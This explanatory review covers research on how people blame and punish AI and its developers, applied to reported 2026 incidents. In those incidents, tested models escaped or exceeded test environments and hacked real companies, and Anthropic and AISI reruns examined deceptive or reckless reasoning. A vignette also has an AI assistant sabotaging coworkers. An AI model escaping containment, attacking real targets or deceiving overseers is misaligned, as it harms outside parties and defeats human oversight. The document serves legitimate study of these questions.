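Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023. The pattern was the same, but agreeing with the AI made a difference of only 0.4 points for either dose. That drop is too large to be due to chance, though recruitment and wording also differed a little.

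In Germany, independent medical experts appointed by the court have more influence on such cases than lay people do, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. They rated the high dose at about 6.1 when the AI had recommended it and 5.3 when it had not. The AI's advice made no significant difference to their ratings of the standard dose. Neither experiment included questions about the AI's developer or the hospital, so they can't show whether responsibility shifted from the doctor to either of them.

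### Who people think should pay

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača, Jeong and Cha asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in legal damages in 37 scenarios from the book by Hidalgo and colleagues. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. The amounts varied a lot between scenarios and depended partly on how wrong the action seemed and whether there was a victim. A handbook chapter, *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), reports that people expected developers to bear the largest share in most cases.

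This fits the blame ratings, in which developers were usually blamed more than the AI. Mock jurors often moved the AI's share to the user or the victim, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey. The survey asked only about users and developers, so respondents could not assign any of the loss to the victim. The lawsuits also involve users and victims who were careless in specific ways.

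People might make developers pay more because they think developers behaved worse or because developers can afford it. In Valerie Hans's research on American juries, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. The research did not support the idea that jurors make companies pay simply because the companies are rich.

### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

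A court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame. Punishment normally requires a wrongdoer, and some philosophers argue that there may not be one when an autonomous machine causes harm.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. He reasoned that people are morally responsible only for what they sufficiently control, and that such a machine may behave in ways its makers, owners and users could neither predict nor prevent. It also makes little sense to blame the machine.

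In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. In Sparrow's view, neither the programmer nor the commanding officer is responsible, because the aircraft learns and makes its own decisions. Holding them responsible would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left home. The aircraft is not responsible either, because only something that can be punished can be responsible, punishment involves suffering, and a machine cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

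The most disputed step is the claim that the humans are not responsible. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they can neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. Sven Nyholm compares them to supervisors, who are sometimes responsible for what their subordinates do. The comparison with parents also seems weak, because parents do not send their grown children on bombing missions.

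In 2016, John Danaher argued that when an agent causes harm, people want to find somebody who deserves punishment. If nobody does, that desire has no proper target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap. He worries that people will punish an innocent programmer, or blame the machine and let a guilty human go unpunished. Companies could encourage them to blame the machine, and people whose wish for punishment often goes unsatisfied might lose trust in the law.

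These arguments lead to different expectations about the public. Sparrow writes that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot. Danaher's argument does not depend on people rejecting this idea, and he warns that they may blame robots when they shouldn't.

### A war crime by a human or a robot

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, turned Sparrow's example into an experiment. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". After exclusions, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

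People considered the bombing about equally wrong whoever did it (p = .207). They held the human pilot more responsible than the robot in all three countries, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The size of this difference did not vary significantly between countries (p = .088).

The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall, and in the United States and Germany separately. In Japan it was not detectably different from the midpoint. Participants had already rated *causal* responsibility in a separate question, so they probably did not mean only that the robot had caused the deaths.

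Sparrow's remark therefore does not describe these people well. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, also provides evidence against it. In two surveys about bail decisions, with 200 people each, participants blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree. The mock jurors were closer to what Sparrow expected, since most never assigned the AI any fault. But they were judging accidents rather than a deliberate killing, they had just learned a legal test, and every point of fault they gave the AI reduced what they could give someone else. None of this affects Sparrow's claim that holding a machine responsible is a mistake, because that claim is not about public opinion.

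Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. (Kneer and Christen's discussion of scapegoating reverses this result, describing people as partly excusing the general.) The average for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the human and robot versions. A fixed amount of responsibility could be moving from the pilot to the general, or people may just be judging the decision to use the machine, as with the company that put a robot in charge of its fields.

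Kneer and Christen see strong retributive inclinations in these ratings, but they did not ask anyone about punishment, and people can hold a general responsible without wanting him imprisoned. They cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people in charge escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a human. The general's responsibility ratings would suggest the opposite.

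### Punishing a machine

In the main study of *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020), 3,315 Americans read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, the average punishment was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Participants wanted to punish the machines even though they thought the machines were hardly aware of what they were doing (0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans).

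On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents also tended to disagree that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offenses (−0.75). Reform was the only purpose they thought punishment might serve (0.55). They did not want machines to own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation, or to have physical independence (−0.55), which the researchers consider necessary for criminal punishment.

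People who expected punishment to achieve retribution or deterrence wanted to punish an AI more (correlations of .28 and .34), but those who thought a machine could learn from punishment did not want to punish it any more than others did (−.02). These results fit Danaher's view better than the idea that "punishing" an AI just means correcting it.

Lima and colleagues conclude that the retribution gap is a serious concern. But participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show, and many wanted no punishment for the machine. The study also did not specify the punishment, so participants did not have to decide whether switching off a robot would satisfy them. They assigned responsibility and punishment to the people and organizations behind the machine too, so they had human targets.

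People may also be less inclined to punish a robot when it is in front of them. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021), by Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, studied reactions to a robot that admits to doing wrong. In two online studies with videos, people were somewhat willing to punish the robot, and this seemed to depend more on its perceived lack of emotions than on its perceived agency. In a third study, participants met the robot in a laboratory and did not want to blame or punish it.

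## Public reactions to AI incidents compared with the experiments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the computer systems of outside companies. The reactions of journalists, officials and the public offer a rough check on four predictions that follow from the experiments:

- People should blame a model more if they hear that it knew about a harm or did not care.
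- Blaming the model should not clear its developer, and the developer should usually get more of the blame.
- A company that calls its model autonomous or unpredictable should escape blame only if people also think the company behaved reasonably.
- One model's wrongdoing should make people think worse of other AI systems.

### What kind of harm it was

According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), configuration errors gave the Anthropic and Meta models access to the open internet, whereas OpenAI's agent found its own way out of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models internet access on purpose and had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

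None of these incidents closely matches the chairman's pollution. The models broke into systems to complete a task, so the break-in was a means, like the bank robbery by the AI in Carro and Lagnado's experiments. The harm to the affected company is more like a side effect. But if a model thought the company was part of a simulation, the harm to a real company was closer to an accident. Much of the argument about these incidents has therefore been about what the models knew.

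### Who does the hacking in headlines and statements

Most headlines describe the AI as the one doing the hacking. Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, opens by adding Meta to "the list of companies with AI agents going rogue". The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the headline "Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google's AI" and jokes that Gemini has finally caught up on "Felony Bench".

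In the statement that Gold quotes, Meta's spokesperson instead said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, "inadvertently allowed" the model onto the internet, and that the model then "exploited a security vulnerability". The statement describes the contractor's mistake and the model's actions, but no action by Meta. The title of a second version of the Reuters story, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), also mentions both the AI's hacking and the mistake.

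A headline that makes an AI system the subject of the sentence is weak evidence, on its own, that people blame the system. People say that a ship hit a bridge without holding the ship responsible, and "AI model hacks company" is shorter than an accurate account of who configured what. Reporters and editors choose the wording, so a headline does not show what readers think. In Dawtry and Callan's experiments, calling a machine a "robot" made only a small difference to how much people blamed it.

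Words that describe the models' minds might matter more. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's models as "attempting to cheat" on a test. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that models "went rogue" with "novel and potentially deceptive" behavior. AISI's wording, as Cyber Daily quotes it, was a little more careful ("signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours"). AISI also admitted that it had set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. It admitted, too, that it had wrongly assumed it did not need to tell the models explicitly not to manipulate people.

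The coverage shows only that mental words are common. To test the prediction about them, researchers would have to give each of these accounts to a different group of readers and ask how much they blame the model.

### Anthropic's change of mind about what its models knew

In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that its Claude models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

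The September assessment blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions. Anthropic defines recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". This differs slightly from the legal meaning because it describes a tendency and does not require the model to know of any risk. Readers who know the word from terms like "reckless driving" may not notice the difference.

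The researchers tested how much the models' stated beliefs mattered by rerunning the models from points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence.

| Model | How it described its target | What happened in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong signs that it was real | Clearer signs of reality made little difference; only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
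| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet, until it realized its mistake and stopped | It usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked significantly less often after clues that nobody had authorized the attack |

This is like the fertilizer experiment in reverse, because Anthropic changed what the model itself was told and measured what it did.

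Mythos 5's behavior resembles the chairman's indifference because the model acted much the same whether or not its target looked real. When it saw signs of the real internet, it sometimes noted in its written reasoning that its next step would work either way. But a model that stubbornly believed it was in a simulation would also ignore such signs, and Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity only "weakly" suggested that its statements might not match its internal state.

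In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its own study of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. These results are better evidence of indifference, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

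Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Participants in the survey experiments did not face this difficulty because they were told that the robot knew about the harmful side effect. The public had only a company's interpretation, which changed within six weeks.

Based on the experiments, people should blame Claude more after reading the September account than the July one, because a reckless model looks worse than a mistaken one. They could easily think worse of Anthropic too, because the company admits a mistake in training in the same assessment. It had left out some exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

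### Whom officials and lawyers pursued

Officials have mostly argued about companies and their executives. In *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, none of the officials and lawyers suggests punishing a model. They disagree about what the humans must have known or intended.

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, said that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". As far as anyone knows, that would exclude all the companies in these incidents. The main American hacking law also refers to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally". Commenting on the law, Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said that even if an AI agent intended to break in, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company that made it.

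Others think the company can be responsible even if it did not intend the break-in. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, said that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. Nelson holds the owner responsible for failing to lock the cage, regardless of what the tiger intended.

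One would expect this pattern from the experiments on dividing blame, with each party judged mainly on its own conduct. However, the law also encourages this pattern, because no court can fine or imprison a model. An official who privately blamed the model would still have to pursue a person or a company.

The companies described the break-ins as unintended results of testing, and OpenAI called its models' behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented". This defense seems to have had mixed success. It fits Patel's and Raj's view that a crime needs criminal intent, but it did not persuade Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, he argued that companies should not be able to call their products potentially out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm. For Hawley, building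 something unpredictable is itself the fault. His reaction supports the prediction that autonomy excuses a company only if the company seems to have behaved reasonably, but it may not represent public opinion.

### What the polls asked

The most relevant poll is British. After reports of the incidents, YouGov asked who bears the most responsibility for cases like these:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
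| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

Seven in ten people therefore chose the company or its staff, which agrees with the experiments on dividing blame. But the AI was apparently not an option, because the published answers add up to 99% without it, and the remaining 1% could be rounding. The poll therefore cannot show whether people would also have blamed the AI, or how much. It also treats building and deploying an AI as the work of one company, so it doesn't separate the developer from the owner.

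Few people blamed the victim, whereas some of the mock jurors had. But the victims in the mock lawsuits had been careless, while the companies in these incidents had mostly just been attacked. People over 65 were somewhat more likely than younger people to choose individual researchers or engineers (21%, compared with 10% to 14%).

YouGov also found that 64% of respondents supported making companies legally liable for damage caused by their AI systems, and 24% favored leaving the industry to regulate itself.

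American polls from the same period measure worry and trust more than blame. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The same poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

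These answers fit the prediction that developers stay blamed, but people who had never heard of the break-ins could have given the same answers. People answered shortly before congressional elections, amid arguments about jobs, electricity prices and human extinction. They can also fear autonomous agents without blaming them.

Campaigners also had reasons to describe the incidents in a particular way. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that reacted to messages about the risks of AI. Its recommended story in favor of safety rules begins with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describes the OpenAI model as escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception", and ends with future catastrophes. If people become angrier after hearing this story, the cause may be the words about deception or the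 mention of catastrophes.

Above all, the polls don't ask about a human who did the same thing. Suppose a company tells a human security tester that an exercise is sealed off from the outside world, but a contractor connects it to the internet by mistake. The tester then breaks into a real company, ignoring signs that it is real. People might blame him much more than they blame Claude, or they might see him as the victim of the contractor's mistake. A poll would have to ask about both cases to show whether people are lenient toward machines.

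### Proposed liability rules

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The bill would apply to the people and companies behind AI agents, although MeriTalk's headline refers to holding "AI Agents Liable". According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that "recklessly" causes damage by hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build reasonable safeguards if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

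This summary describes the operator as knowing and the agent as reckless. A court that took that literally would have to decide whether software can be aware of a risk, which Anthropic's researchers could not agree on even though they had the full records. The rule for developers avoids this problem because "had reason to know" is close to negligence, and a court can apply it by looking only at what the company did.

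The draft SAFE AI Act goes further and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company could not then defend itself by saying that nobody intended the break-in. The draft has one Republican backer, and Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarized on December 4. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover this kind of testing because of an exemption for research.

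Some companies are trying to move liability toward their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a law firm, describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make a business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The contract settles who pays, but YouGov's results suggest that the public would still blame the company that built the system. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of models.

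### Whether one AI's wrongdoing counts against the others

Meta was the third company to disclose a break-in. National Public Radio's host introduced the network's report on the disclosure, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), with "Artificial intelligence has once again been caught breaking into other people's computers." By saying "once again," the host treated models from three companies as one repeat offender.

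Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis tested whether people think in this way. In the first study of *The AI Double Standard*, 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant in an office. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and many coworkers get into trouble for poor performance. In the other, it installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law, and gave the same ratings for chatbot or human assistants in general.

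In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. The table shows the average ratings for the assistant's group.

| Group | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

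When one assistant committed sabotage, whether human or AI, people thought worse of similar assistants, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between humans and AIs (p = .07). In the second study, sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general but not of humans in general, a significant difference (p < .001). People's willingness to treat AIs with moral concern also fell, from 4.28 to 3.65, while the fall for humans was not significant.

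Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly than humans. The sabotage did worsen participants' opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humans, but even afterwards they thought AIs less likely to do wrong (3.61 compared with 4.15). Their opinion of humans was already fairly low, so one bad assistant gave them little reason to lower it further.

The researchers suggest that people see AIs as much alike and have too little experience of them to have settled opinions. If so, some of the spillover is reasonable. Someone who has met thousands of people but knows little about AI learns more about AI from a single system than about humanity from Ezal, who teaches them almost nothing about people in general. Different AI models may also share training methods and therefore faults, unlike two office workers.

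The paper is less reliable on how people judged the individual assistant. According to its text, sabotage raised the wrongdoing rating more for the chatbot than for the human in the first study, but the printed averages rose less for the chatbot (1.90 points, from 2.63 to 4.53) than for the human (2.63 points, from 2.67 to 5.30). In the second study, the two rises were almost the same. The finding about groups does not depend on this comparison. The sabotage in the story is also deliberate, so the paper does not show whether a foreseen side effect would damage the reputation of other AIs as much.

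American polls show little sign that opinions of AI became worse after July, as they should have if the break-ins of 2026 had a large effect of this kind. In late September, 53% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference that could be due to chance.

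These questions are broader than the ones about Ezal, and many respondents may have been thinking about their jobs. The spillover may also fade. Participants in the experiments rated AIs immediately after reading about the sabotage, and Manoli and colleagues suggest repeating the questions weeks or months later.
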